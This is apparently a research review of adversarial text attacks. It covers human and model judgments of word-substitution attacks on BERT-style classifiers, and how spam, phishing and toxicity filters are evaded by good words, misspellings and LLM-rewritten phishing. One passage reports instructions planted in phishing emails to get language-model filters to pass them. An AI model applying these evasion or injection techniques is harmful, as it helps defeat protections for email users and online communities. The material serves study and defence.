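Studies of whether attacks preserve meaning have had very different results. In *PromptRobust* (2023), which tests language models on altered prompts, five volunteers judged that at least 85% of the alterations kept the meaning. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), readers, who could also call a text nonsensical, judged that 7% of the attack's texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The attacks themselves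 probably explain much of this difference. BeamAttack deletes words and takes replacements from a masked model, while the PromptRobust team tuned its attacks to preserve meaning.

A survey by Tonni and colleagues shows the effect of instructions more clearly. Raters scored film reviews from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Unaltered reviews averaged 2.05. In a smaller survey, raters also read in the instructions that altered sentences outnumbered real ones, which was true. Unaltered reviews then averaged 2.42, the same as altered reviews had scored without the hint. The attacks ranked in the same order in both surveys, so comparisons between attacks seem more reliable than absolute scores.

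### Nine attacks and 378 readers

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people all four questions. The texts came from nine word-based attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and from three collections of reviews: IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. No text was longer than 50 words.

Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, and judged the sentiment, grammar, clarity and origin of each. Anyone who called a text computer-altered also marked the suspicious words. Participants then looked for the changed words in four more altered texts, this time knowing how many words had been changed. Finally, they compared those four texts with the originals.

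Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that participants mislabelled 28.14% of the altered texts. Participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the 28.14%.

Participants judged 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals to be computer-altered. Since they saw equal numbers of each, they were right about 69% of the time. Morris and colleagues had found almost the same accuracy, 69.2%, for TextFooler alone.

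Finding the altered words was harder. In the texts they suspected, participants marked 45.28% of them. When they knew the number of changes, they found 52.38%. Random picking would have found roughly a quarter, because the attacks had changed about that share of the words.

The table shows how much the attacks differed. Its meaning scores come from the side-by-side comparison and range from 1 (not preserved) to 4 (preserved).

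| Attack | Method | Correct label | Thought computer-altered | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Masked model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA, a faster GeneticAttack | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
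| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |

Readers found texts from BAE and CLARE among the least suspicious, but identified their original labels only slightly more often than by guessing. A word that is likely according to a masked language model can still reverse a review's sentiment. Readers more often suspected that TextFooler's texts had been altered, but usually identified the original label. If the two judgements were independent, about 27% of BAE's texts would both keep the right label and look unaltered, compared with 33% for TextFooler and 45% for FGA.

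Dyrmishi and colleagues found that texts with more changed words looked more suspicious and were less clear, but they found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether readers chose the correct label. A cap on changed words therefore seems to do more to limit suspicion than to ensure that readers still choose the correct label.

Clarity was closely related to suspicion. Readers suspected 25.5% of the altered texts they rated very clear and 86.8% of those they rated not clear.

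Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers suspected 44.6% of altered texts with grammatical errors and 73.0% of those without, so errors seemed to make a text look more human. But they may have counted the answers the wrong way round, because the question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", and "yes" should mean that the text had no errors.

Such a mistake would explain two other odd results. Readers apparently found fewer errors when an attack changed more words. They also found errors in only 23.7% of BERT-Attack's texts when they saw each text on its own, the lowest figure for any attack. But in side-by-side comparisons, they said BERT-Attack had added errors 55.4% of the time, the highest figure. The paper's conclusion that grammar has little to do with naturalness is therefore doubtful.

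The grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers who saw both the original and altered versions said the attack had added errors in 40.6%. A limit based on LanguageTool would therefore let through many changes that readers consider ungrammatical.

### Suspicion on a five-point scale

Tonni and colleagues wanted to know whether readers found a text suspicious and, if so, how suspicious. They report 3,715 ratings from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, covering 3,015 sentences from MR. One-fifth of the sentences were originals. The rest came from four attacks on BERT, which all altered the same reviews.

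The altered sentences had an average suspicion score of 2.42, compared with 2.05 for the originals. Sentences altered by BAE were the most suspicious, averaging 2.68, followed by those from a misspelling attack by Danish Pruthi and colleagues at 2.55. TextFooler averaged 2.24 and GeneticAttack 2.23, and their differences from the originals were just short of statistically significant.

To report a percentage of suspicious texts, researchers have to choose the point on the scale at which a text counts as suspicious. The table compares three possible cutoffs with the yes-or-no answers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey.

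| What counts as suspicious | Originals | Altered texts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 4 and 5 | 17% | 27% | 10 |
| Scores of 3 to 5 | 24% | 36% | 12 |
| Scores of 2 to 5 | 61% | 71% | 10 |
| "Computer-altered" in the yes-or-no survey | 21% | 60% | 39 |

The figure for altered texts rises from 27% to 71% mainly because scores of 2, which mean "probably written by a human", are counted as suspicious. Raters gave this score to more than a third of the sentences, but it expresses only slight doubt about a text.

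Tonni and colleagues note that 71% is closer than 27% to the earlier survey's 60.33%. But the cutoff that gives 71% for altered texts also counts 61% of the originals as suspicious, compared with 21% in the earlier survey. No cutoff on the scale reproduces the earlier results for both kinds of text, so the two groups of readers differed in how well they could tell altered texts from originals.

Raters also often disagreed about individual sentences. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same score to only 43. The highest and lowest scores for a sentence differed by 1.8 points on average. If raters had picked scores at random, in the same overall proportions, the average difference would have been about 2.1 points. Averaging scores over hundreds of sentences can still reveal a difference between attacks, but one person's score is weak evidence about a particular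 sentence.

### Why the two surveys disagree

Both surveys found the genetic attack least suspicious, but they disagree about BAE and TextFooler. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers suspected 50.6% of BAE's texts and 61.5% of TextFooler's. In the later survey, BAE scored clearly worse than TextFooler. Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why, and nobody has run an experiment to find out, but several differences in design could matter.

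How Dyrmishi and colleagues selected the texts may matter most. They sampled evenly across levels of change, up to 40% of the words, where an attack had produced enough texts. In the first part of their questionnaire, about 78% of the TextFooler texts that people judged had more than 20% of their words changed, compared with 67% for BAE. TextFooler normally changes about 17% of the words on MR. Since heavily altered texts looked more suspicious, this sampling probably made TextFooler look worse than it would in ordinary use. It would also help explain why readers in this survey were better at recognising altered texts in general. FGA had an advantage because it never changes more than 20% of the words.

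The two studies also gave participants different instructions and questions. Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants that the program replaced words, and asked about grammar and clarity just before asking whether a computer had altered the text. This may have encouraged people to look for badly chosen words. Tonni and colleagues mentioned changes to characters as well as words, and asked only for a suspicion score.

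Chance could also have contributed. The earlier survey's figures for BAE and TextFooler come from about 230 and 190 judgements. Two samples of this size would differ by 11 points by chance only about one time in 40, but a few such differences are likely when comparing nine attacks. The later survey has about 600 sentences per attack, all based on the same originals, so its ranking of BAE and TextFooler is probably more reliable for short film reviews.

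### A learned suspicion score

Tonni and colleagues used their ratings to train a program that predicts how suspicious people will find a text. It averages the predictions of a version of BERT, which takes the text as input, and a model that combines 322 numerical features, including word vectors, grammar checks, outputs from attack detectors and a suspicion score from GPT-4. One feature is the share of words changed, which an attacker knows but the recipient of a message does not.

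On the 315 sentences with three ratings, the combined program's predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the median human score, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship. Its two models did worse separately, with correlations of 0.396 for BERT and 0.456 for the features. The combined program did best on originals (0.50) and misspellings (0.49), and worst on sentences from BAE (0.15), the attack that raters found most suspicious.

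The researchers then added the program to TextFooler as an extra constraint that rejected any candidate with a predicted score above 2.5. They found 61 ordinary TextFooler texts above this limit, and for 42 of them the constrained attack produced a version with a lower predicted score. After excluding versions with implausibly low predictions, they showed 23 pairs to human raters.

Five people judged each pair and chose the version that looked more like human writing. A majority preferred the constrained version in 18 of the 23 pairs, a statistically significant result. In a separate test, the average suspicion score fell from 2.61 to 2.26, close to the average for TextFooler's texts overall. In this small sample, the constraint improved some of the attack's worst texts.

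In one pair, TextFooler changed "the skirmishes for power" to "the intermingled for power", while the constrained attack wrote "the struggles for power". All five raters preferred the constrained version. But in another example from Tonni and colleagues, the constrained attack produced "make chan's action sequences tedium", which the scoring program rated less suspicious than the original sentence. Three of the five raters preferred TextFooler's "uninspiring". An attack that searches for low scores tends to find mistakes like this in the scoring program. The raters also didn't check whether the less suspicious versions had kept their labels, and BAE's results show why this check matters.

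### What similarity and perplexity predict

Tonni and colleagues compared their suspicion scores with 11 automatic measures of how similar a changed text is to its original. All the correlations were weak. The strongest was −0.138, for BLEURT, a measure trained on human ratings of text. BERTScore's main version reached −0.094. Disagreement between raters weakens any such correlation, but it can't fully explain these results, because the trained program did much better on the sentences with three ratings.

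BLEURT was more informative about averages. Its average scores were 0.489 for GeneticAttack and 0.448 for TextFooler, but 0.159 for BAE and 0.126 for the misspelling attack. The human ratings split the attacks into the same two groups. A measure can therefore separate good attacks from bad ones on average and still be a poor constraint, because a constraint is applied to one text at a time.

Neither survey compared its ratings with perplexity or Universal Sentence Encoder scores. Guo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They asked ten volunteers to label texts from five attacks, with 50 texts per attack from each of two datasets. The table shows the volunteers' answers for MR alongside each attack's average automatic scores at the same query budget.

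| Attack on MR | Correct label | Encoder similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBA | 70.4% | 0.869 | 207 |
| LeapAttack | 67.5% | 0.844 | 234 |
| TextHoaxer | 66.0% | 0.842 | 243 |
| HQA-Attack | 65.2% | 0.854 | 229 |
| HLA | 62.8% | 0.747 | 371 |

Both measures rank the same attacks best and worst as the volunteers do, but they rank HQA-Attack second, while the volunteers rank it fourth. The differences in the volunteers' results are small, since two percentage points correspond to the labels of a single text. The attacks with better scores also changed fewer words, so it's unclear from the table whether similarity or perplexity adds anything to a count of edits.

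The absolute similarity scores are misleading. Four of the five attacks averaged above 0.8, a threshold some attacks use to preserve meaning, yet volunteers chose a different label at least 29% of the time. On the longer IMDB reviews, HQA-Attack averaged 0.899, and volunteers chose the right label 88.3% of the time. A threshold calibrated on one dataset may therefore be much too loose on another.

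### Language models as judges

A large language model can answer the same questions as a human reader at much lower cost. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label the output of the same five attacks. On MR and IMDB, GPT-4o's share of correct labels was within about four percentage points of the volunteers' share for every attack. However, GPT-4o judged texts made with smaller query budgets than the ones the volunteers judged, so the comparison doesn't measure agreement on individual texts.

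A model that judges labels is also a classifier, so an adversarial example may fool it too. It would then mark a label as changed when a person would not. This is plausible here because, in a separate test, LBA also fooled a smaller GPT-4o model on most of the film reviews.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the judgments of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, with those of two people. All three used the same instructions to judge whether altered texts kept their meaning in 150 examples. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.680 between the model and one person, 0.639 between the model and the other, and 0.634 between the two people. On this question, the model agreed with the two people about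 as well as they agreed with each other.

Suspicion seems harder for models to judge. Tonni and colleagues had GPT-4 rate sentences on their five-point scale and concluded from the spread of its scores that it was better at detecting alterations than at predicting human suspicion. It gave a 4 to a genuine review because of the phrase "yawning with admiration", and a 1 to a TextFooler text in which "hypnotic music" had become "melodious music". GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better, but a more capable model could also detect alterations that people miss, making it a worse substitute for human readers.

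Instructions also affect the scores that model judges give. *SilentStriker* (2025), which studies how to damage a language model by flipping bits in its memory, uses a judge model instructed to score naturalness as generously as possible. Meaningless text with recognisable words can score 60 to 80 out of 100. Such a scale can distinguish language from gibberish but would be almost useless for detecting a badly chosen synonym.

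Asking for several scores at once can also let one score influence another. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes a competition for automatic meeting minutes in which 45 sets of minutes were matched to the wrong meetings. The model judges gave these minutes lower scores for fluency as well as relevance, although the mismatch didn't make them less fluent. The effect was clearest when one prompt asked for all the scores. An evaluator of adversarial texts should therefore ask about meaning and naturalness separately, and show the original text only for the question about meaning.

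*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees more with the others. The model passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons, with an allowance for its lower cost. The test needs at least three annotators, so the study with two people could not have used it. Even if a model passed on suspicion ratings, that would reveal little about individual texts, because the model would only have to match raters who barely agree with one another.

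## Evading spam, phishing and toxicity filters

Spammers, phishers and people who post abuse have a reason to disguise their messages from classifiers, but the changes they can make are limited because each message must still serve its purpose once it is past the filter. Much of the research on adversarial text instead uses film reviews, which few people have a reason to disguise. Most of the evidence on spam, phishing and toxicity filters comes from stored collections of messages, some more than twenty years old. The main exception is a 2022 study of toxic comments that also tested online services in public use.

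### What each sender can afford to change

A spam message has to present an offer and a way to respond, and a recipient who wants the product may put up with clumsy grammar and a few odd words. Phishing is harder because the message has to pass as one from a bank, an employer or a colleague and get the recipient to click a link or hand over a password. Errors that a bank wouldn't make can ruin it. An abusive comment only has to be understood, so it can work even if its target notices that the writer has disguised a word.

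The filter and the reader also work from different material, because the filter receives an email's code while the reader sees the page it produces. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, list tricks known since 2004 that exploit this difference, such as fake formatting tags and layouts that hide a message's real content from the filter. Text that never appears on the screen can't make the reader suspicious or change what the visible message means, so the sender can write anything there. Look-alike characters exploit the same difference.

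Filters also have information that most readers ignore, including the real destination of a link and the technical headers that help verify the sender. Rewording the message doesn't change this information, so a test that gives a classifier only the text can't show how often a message would get past a complete mail system.

The table shows how tightly each family of constraint limits the three kinds of sender.

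| Family | Spam | Phishing | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Tight: the offer must survive | Tight: the request must survive | Tight: the insult must survive |
| Grammar | Loose | Tight if the supposed sender writes well | Loose |
| Overlap with an earlier text | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Not arousing suspicion | Moderate | Tight | Loose |

### Good words

Many spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from each word separately:

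score = log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | ham)]

A word that is more common in spam raises a message's score, and a word that is more common in legitimate email, or "ham", lowers it. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 0, and an advertisement scores 6. If the sender adds twelve words that each lower the score by 0.5, the score falls to 0 and the message gets through with its offer unchanged.

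In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between the sender and the filter's designer. The sender looks for the changes that take the least effort to get a message past the filter, and the designer anticipates those changes and adjusts the filter to catch them. A year later Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek used Hotmail data to measure the effect of what they called good word attacks. Some of their simulated attackers chose words to add without any feedback, while others could send test messages to the filter. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reports that Lowd and Meek found that a fairly small number of easily identified words could get about half of the blocked spam through.

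Adding good words to an email dilutes the advertisement in it, much as ordinary prose around an odd phrase dilutes that phrase's effect on a perplexity score. Later researchers countered this by dividing each email into segments and classifying it as a collection of those segments, to keep harmless padding in one from cancelling out an advertisement in another. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe two such filters, both of which resisted good words better than standard filters did.

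Newer filters take account of word order, so adding words typical of legitimate email might work less well on them. Tang and Li tested this with BERT and GPT-2, which they trained as spam filters on two old email collections, Enron and LingSpam. Enron combines the business email of a failed energy company with spam from other sources. LingSpam comes mainly from a mailing list for linguists.

Tang and Li chose their "magic words" with a much simpler classifier. A word qualified if it occurred only in legitimate email and was among the words that did most to change that classifier's output from spam to ham. This gave 11 words for Enron and 23 for LingSpam. They added the words to spam messages, either as a bare list or worked into sentences, without first trying them on BERT or GPT-2. The table gives the share of Enron spam that got through after two rounds of training.

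| Position of the added text | GPT-2, words | GPT-2, sentence | BERT, words | BERT, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Beginning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 49.8% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 5.0% |
| End | 5.4% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

Tang and Li's filters read only the first 32 tokens of each message. The sentence they added to Enron spam has 27 words, which exceed that limit once the punctuation is counted. With the sentence at the beginning, the filter probably read none of the spam. Text added at the end of a long email would fall outside the limit and make no difference. This is a simpler explanation than Tang and Li's, which is that the opening of an email shapes how the model interprets the rest. The results therefore show little about how a filter that reads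 the whole message would respond to good words, but they do show that a filter is easy to evade if it reads less of the message than the recipient does.

Recipients also read from the top, and Tang and Li point out that irrelevant text there is likely to make them dismiss the message, whereas text further down is less visible but also less effective against the filter. Some of the magic words were also specific to Enron, such as the name of its online trading platform, so there is no reason to expect another company's filter to associate them with legitimate email.

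### Attacks that remove the spammer's own words

Hotoğlu and colleagues compared attacks on six neural-network spam filters. They trained and tested the filters on three public collections and give the most detail for Enron. To choose which words to alter, they ran each word on its own through one of the filters, an LSTM (a network that reads words in sequence), and scored how strongly it indicated spam. They then altered the highest-scoring words and tested all six filters. The table shows the accuracy of four of them on Enron.

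| Filter | Unaltered | Words made unknown | Words deleted | Letters inserted | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 65.4% | 64.4% | 96.3% |
| CNN, which detects short word patterns | 98.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 97.1% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 97.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 96.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 55.4% | 81.3% | 63.7% | 93.8% |

The test set has about as many spam messages as legitimate ones, so an accuracy of 55.4% is little better than guessing. But a spammer could hardly use the attacks in the second and third columns of results. Deleting the words that most strongly indicate spam may delete the offer. The "unknown" attack replaces a word with a marker that exists only inside the filter, so no recipient could read it. The nearest equivalent in a real email is a misspelling that is not in the filter's vocabulary.

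Inserting letters is more realistic because a reader can often work out the original word. Hotoğlu and colleagues inserted letters amounting to about 30% of a word's length. Their example turns "localhost" into "loscahblhost", which many readers would struggle to recognize. They report no human ratings, so the changes that got some messages past the filter may also have made them useless to the spammer.

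Synonyms did little damage, but this is weak evidence that the filters resist them, because many of the chosen words had no listed synonym and were left unchanged. How the words were chosen also mattered. When Hotoğlu and colleagues chose them the usual way, by replacing each word in its context and measuring the effect, inserting letters lowered the LSTM's accuracy only to 96.1%.

They also tried a modern version of the good word attack, adding a sentence from legitimate email to each spam message. The LSTM's accuracy barely changed, while DistilBERT's fell to 92.2% and a simple fully connected network's fell from 98.4% to 91.2%. Since about half the test messages are spam, the last drop means roughly 15 more of every 100 spam messages got through.

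The filters scored lowest on emails written from scratch rather than altered from existing ones. Hotoğlu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. DistilBERT classified 71% correctly, and the other five filters managed between 32% and 46%, worse than guessing. The filters were trained on Enron emails from around 2000, so much of this failure probably comes from the change in style rather than from any attempt to disguise spam.

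### Why fluent phishing looks honest

Language models have made bad spelling and awkward grammar much less useful as signs of phishing. They also undermine perplexity as a test. A language model builds text from tokens to which it assigns high probability, so a similar model will usually give that text a low perplexity, whatever its purpose. In the comparison described earlier, for example, GPT-2 gave text from Mistral-7B a much lower perplexity than human text. A generated phishing email could therefore pass a perplexity ceiling more easily than a hurried note from a colleague.

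Flagging messages with very low perplexity wouldn't solve the problem, because honest people also use language models to write their email. At best, such a test can show that a machine wrote the message, but not the message's purpose.

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised in 2026), which reviews 56 studies and adds its own tests, found that machine writing also weakens other signs of phishing. The tests scored messages for combinations of persuasive tactics, such as an appeal to authority together with a claim of scarcity. Among messages written by people, phishing scored higher than legitimate email on every combination reported. Among machine-written messages, phishing scored higher on only two combinations, both by small margins, and legitimate email scored higher on twelve.

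The reason is that the legitimate messages had changed as well. On one measure of friendliness, the median score of machine-written phishing was 0.70 higher than that of human-written phishing, and for legitimate email the difference was 0.81. The messages came from different collections, so authorship may not account for the whole shift. Even so, a detector that learned from human-written phishing to treat a friendly, persuasive tone as a sign of phishing would now find that tone in ordinary business email.

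Fluent phishing also seems to work on people. Chen and colleagues cite field figures that Microsoft published in 2026, in which phishing operations that used AI had click rates of up to 54%, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. The 54% is a maximum and the 12% is a typical rate, so the usual advantage is probably smaller.

### Rewriting methods and generators

Chen and colleagues tested ten phishing and spam detectors as released, on public datasets rather than live mail. Five came from academic research and five from industry, including SpamAssassin and Rspamd, open-source filters that many mail servers run. The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed phishing and false alarms. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

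Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written messages than on human-written ones. SecureNet, the best on human-written messages, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. These two sets of messages differ in more than authorship, but Chen and colleagues also made two better-controlled comparisons. In one, they rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. In the other, they kept the instructions the same and changed only the language model that generated the phishing messages. The table shows some of the scores.

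| Detector | Synonyms | Free rewriting | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Rspamd | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

ScamLLM did no better than chance when a language model could change almost anything in the messages except names and similar details. SpamAssassin, however, did better on these rewritten messages than on messages altered with synonyms. No model's messages were hardest for every detector, so a company that tests its filter on one model's phishing can't assume that the result holds for another's.

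Two phishing detectors can have the same low score but be of little use in an office for opposite reasons. The academic detectors SecureNet and XGBoost both scored 0.20, but SecureNet caught only 7.4% of DeepSeek's phishing messages, while XGBoost caught 87.8%. If the test had equal numbers of phishing and legitimate messages, these figures imply that SecureNet flagged almost no legitimate email and XGBoost flagged about 72% of it.

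Chen and colleagues also compared the messages that detectors missed after free rewriting with those they detected. For SecureNet and PhishingV3, requests to log in or check an account were 36 to 38 percentage points less common in the missed messages. Requests to submit information were 32 to 39 points less common, and explicit urgency was about 15 points less common. The rewriting had apparently softened the parts that tell the victim what to do.

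Some of the rewritten messages that evaded detection may not have met the phisher's own constraint, which is that the email still works as phishing. Chen and colleagues treat the phishing objective as preserved, but an email that no longer asks directly for a password may collect fewer passwords. They acknowledge that researchers in this field usually check whether a text looks like plausible phishing, and seldom check whether people would click, pay or disclose anything.

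### General-purpose language models as phishing filters

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari et al., 2025) tested three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, on 2,000 emails from a public dataset, half of them phishing. The models were 95%, 94% and 88% accurate, respectively. The researchers then took phishing emails that all three had identified correctly and had GPT-4o rewrite them in polished business English, keeping the same requests. After they discarded refusals and damaged texts, 189 rewritten emails remained.

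| Model | Rewritten phishing that got through | Legitimate English email wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 24.1% |

The last column comes from a separate test in the same study, with 170 legitimate emails. The models rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Grok-3 caught every rewritten email but also flagged nearly a quarter of the legitimate ones, so its apparent robustness may largely reflect a tendency to label any email as phishing. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and all three date from 2024 or 2025. Still, a filter's attack success rate is hard to interpret without its false positive rate.

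These rates are much lower than those of word-swapping attacks on BERT, but the comparison isn't fair because each email was rewritten only once, with no feedback from the filter. An attacker who could try ten versions would probably do better.

Unlike naive Bayes, a filter that follows instructions can also be attacked with instructions written into the email. When Hasan and colleagues added one kind of instruction to 1,000 phishing emails, 1.3% got past Claude Sonnet 4, 4.2% past GPT-4o and 12.3% past Grok-3. Across six kinds of instruction, added to the emails already rewritten in business English, fewer than 3% got past any of the models. A recipient would surely find such an instruction strange, so an attacker has good reason to hide it from view.

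### Correcting the spelling before classification

Phishers may still misspell words to get past a filter, though the errors can make their emails less convincing. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) tried to counter this by cleaning each email before classification. One program corrects the spelling, allowing up to two edits per word, and another splits run-together words. For example, "settlment" becomes "settlement" and "travelagency" becomes "travel agency".

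Kulal and colleagues trained several classifiers on phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and tested them on phishing emails from 2015 onwards. The legitimate emails in both sets came from Enron. The tests used stored messages rather than a live mail system, although Kulal and colleagues call the second set a deployment setting.

Spelling correction greatly reduced the share of misspelled phishing emails that evaded detection. The researchers attacked about 500 phishing emails with the misspelling attack DeepWordBug. One of their better classifiers was a small neural network that used averaged word vectors. Without spelling correction, 260 of the 460 emails attacked (57%) still evaded it after routine processing. In the version with spelling correction, 412 of 435 emails fooled the classifier at first, but only 46 (11%) still evaded it after the cleaning step.

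The attack seems to have searched for misspellings that fooled the classifier alone, with the cleaning applied afterwards. An attacker who knew about the spelling corrector could search for misspellings that still work after correction, such as ones that need more than two edits to fix or that the corrector changes to the wrong word. The 11% is therefore probably too low for an informed attacker.

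On unaltered email, cleaning raised the share of phishing that the same type of classifier caught from 90.1% to 93.1%, but lowered the share of its alarms that were correct from 83.4% to 77.2%. Kulal and colleagues describe the cleaned versions as consistently better, but the results in their tables are mixed. Correcting the text may also remove useful evidence, since a real bank is unlikely to write "acc0unt".

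### Misspellings that people actually use

Misspelling suits an abusive comment much better than a phishing email. A misspelling such as "goodd" makes the text unlikely under a language model, but readers can recognize the word from its sound or shape and may not care how it looks. The classifier receives different tokens, often fragments that rarely appear in the insults it was trained on. Innocent misspellings are also common in online comments, so a moderator who blocked every unlikely word would block many harmless people.

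*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) collected altered spellings that people had already used to disguise words. Its program, ANTHRO, extracted over 600,000 variant spellings from about 18 million texts, including online comments, tweets and search queries. ANTHRO groups words by sound, using an extended form of Soundex, an old code for indexing surnames. It groups "republican" with "republikan" because they sound alike, whereas a random swap such as "garbage" to "gabrage" changes the sound. The extension treats look-alike characters such as "0" and "o" as the same and can encode more of a word's opening letters. ANTHRO then keeps only the variants within a small edit distance of the target word.

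Le and colleagues generated variants of offensive words with four attacks, then searched real comments for them to see how realistic they were. On Reddit, they counted a variant only if at least 50 people had used it.

| Attack | Variants found on Reddit | Variants found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |

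ANTHRO had a built-in advantage because it took its variants from similar sources. Still, the comparison shows that most invented misspellings bear little resemblance to the ones people choose. It also shows that a spelling that is rare in the edited prose used to train a model may be common in comment threads.

Human variants were also harder to clean away. Le and colleagues tested the attacks against RoBERTa with and without three cleaning steps, which removed accents, replaced look-alike characters and corrected misspellings. Averaged over three collections of toxic, hateful and bullying comments, the attack success rates were:

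| Attack on RoBERTa | No cleaning | All three steps |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER (accented letters) | 99.7% | 11.3% |
| DeepWordBug (mainly look-alike characters in this test) | 44.0% | 1.7% |
| TextBugger (typos and other character edits) | 78.7% | 63.7% |
| ANTHRO | 85.0% | 84.3% |

An attack that follows one fixed rule is easy to reverse once the defender knows the rule. People's misspellings follow many rules at once, including repeated letters, hyphens and capitals inside a word. Capitals affected the results because RoBERTa is case-sensitive and the version of BERT in the study is not. ANTHRO's average success rate against BERT was 75% without cleaning and 63% with it.

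Human judges more often chose ANTHRO's texts than TextBugger's as closer to the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a person. Some explained that ANTHRO's changes looked like genuine typos or kept the sound of the word. For instance, they found "faiilure" more intelligible than TextBugger's "faioure".

Le and colleagues also tested 200 toxic comments on Perspective, a live service that publishers and online platforms used to detect toxicity. The unaltered comments gave a score of 0.95. The paper calls this score precision, but it is presumably the share recognised as toxic, since all the comments were toxic. Replacing a random half of each comment with human-written variants lowered the score only to 0.82. An attack that searched variants from both ANTHRO and TextBugger for the most damaging ones lowered it to 0.12.

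The difference between 0.82 and 0.12 matters for judging the threat because ordinary creative spelling caused the service only modest trouble in 2022. Most of the damage came from a systematic search that few angry commenters would carry out, though someone with a program and access to the scores could. The combined attack also worked outside abuse detection, succeeding on 86% of texts against Google's live sentiment classifier and on all the texts tested against its topic classifier.

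As a defence, Le and colleagues trained a network on the sounds of words instead of their spelling. This cut ANTHRO's success rate to between 2% and 15%, but worked poorly against the combined attack because TextBugger's variants often change how a word sounds. BERT trained on variants from a separate set of news comments did better against the combined attack, which still succeeded on about 70% of toxic and bullying comments.

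### Switching off an attention head

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) examined the attention heads of toxicity classifiers to find the ones that attacks exploit. Attention heads are the components of a transformer network that determine which other tokens each token draws information from. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa in the study have 144 each.

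The white-box attack replaced words, not letters. In one example, it changed "observations" to "terms" in a remark comparing somebody's views to those of imbeciles, and the classifier stopped labeling the remark as toxic. In another, it changed "USA" to "us" in a harmless complaint about immigration rules, and the classifier labeled the complaint as toxic.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga collected the texts on which the attack had succeeded, then set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured accuracy on those texts. For RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, switching off a single head raised accuracy by 70.4 percentage points, from almost zero. For BERT, the largest gain from switching off one head was 50.5 points. Heads chosen using half of the attacked texts worked equally well on the other half, so the result didn't depend on the particular examples used.

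Accuracy started near zero only because the test consisted of successful attacks. The attack had succeeded on 2,415 of the 7,400 comments it tried against RoBERTa (32.6%). Only 583 of the 7,400 were toxic, so at least 1,832 of the successes (76%) must have been harmless comments pushed towards "toxic". Nobody has an obvious reason to reword a harmless comment so that a filter blocks it.

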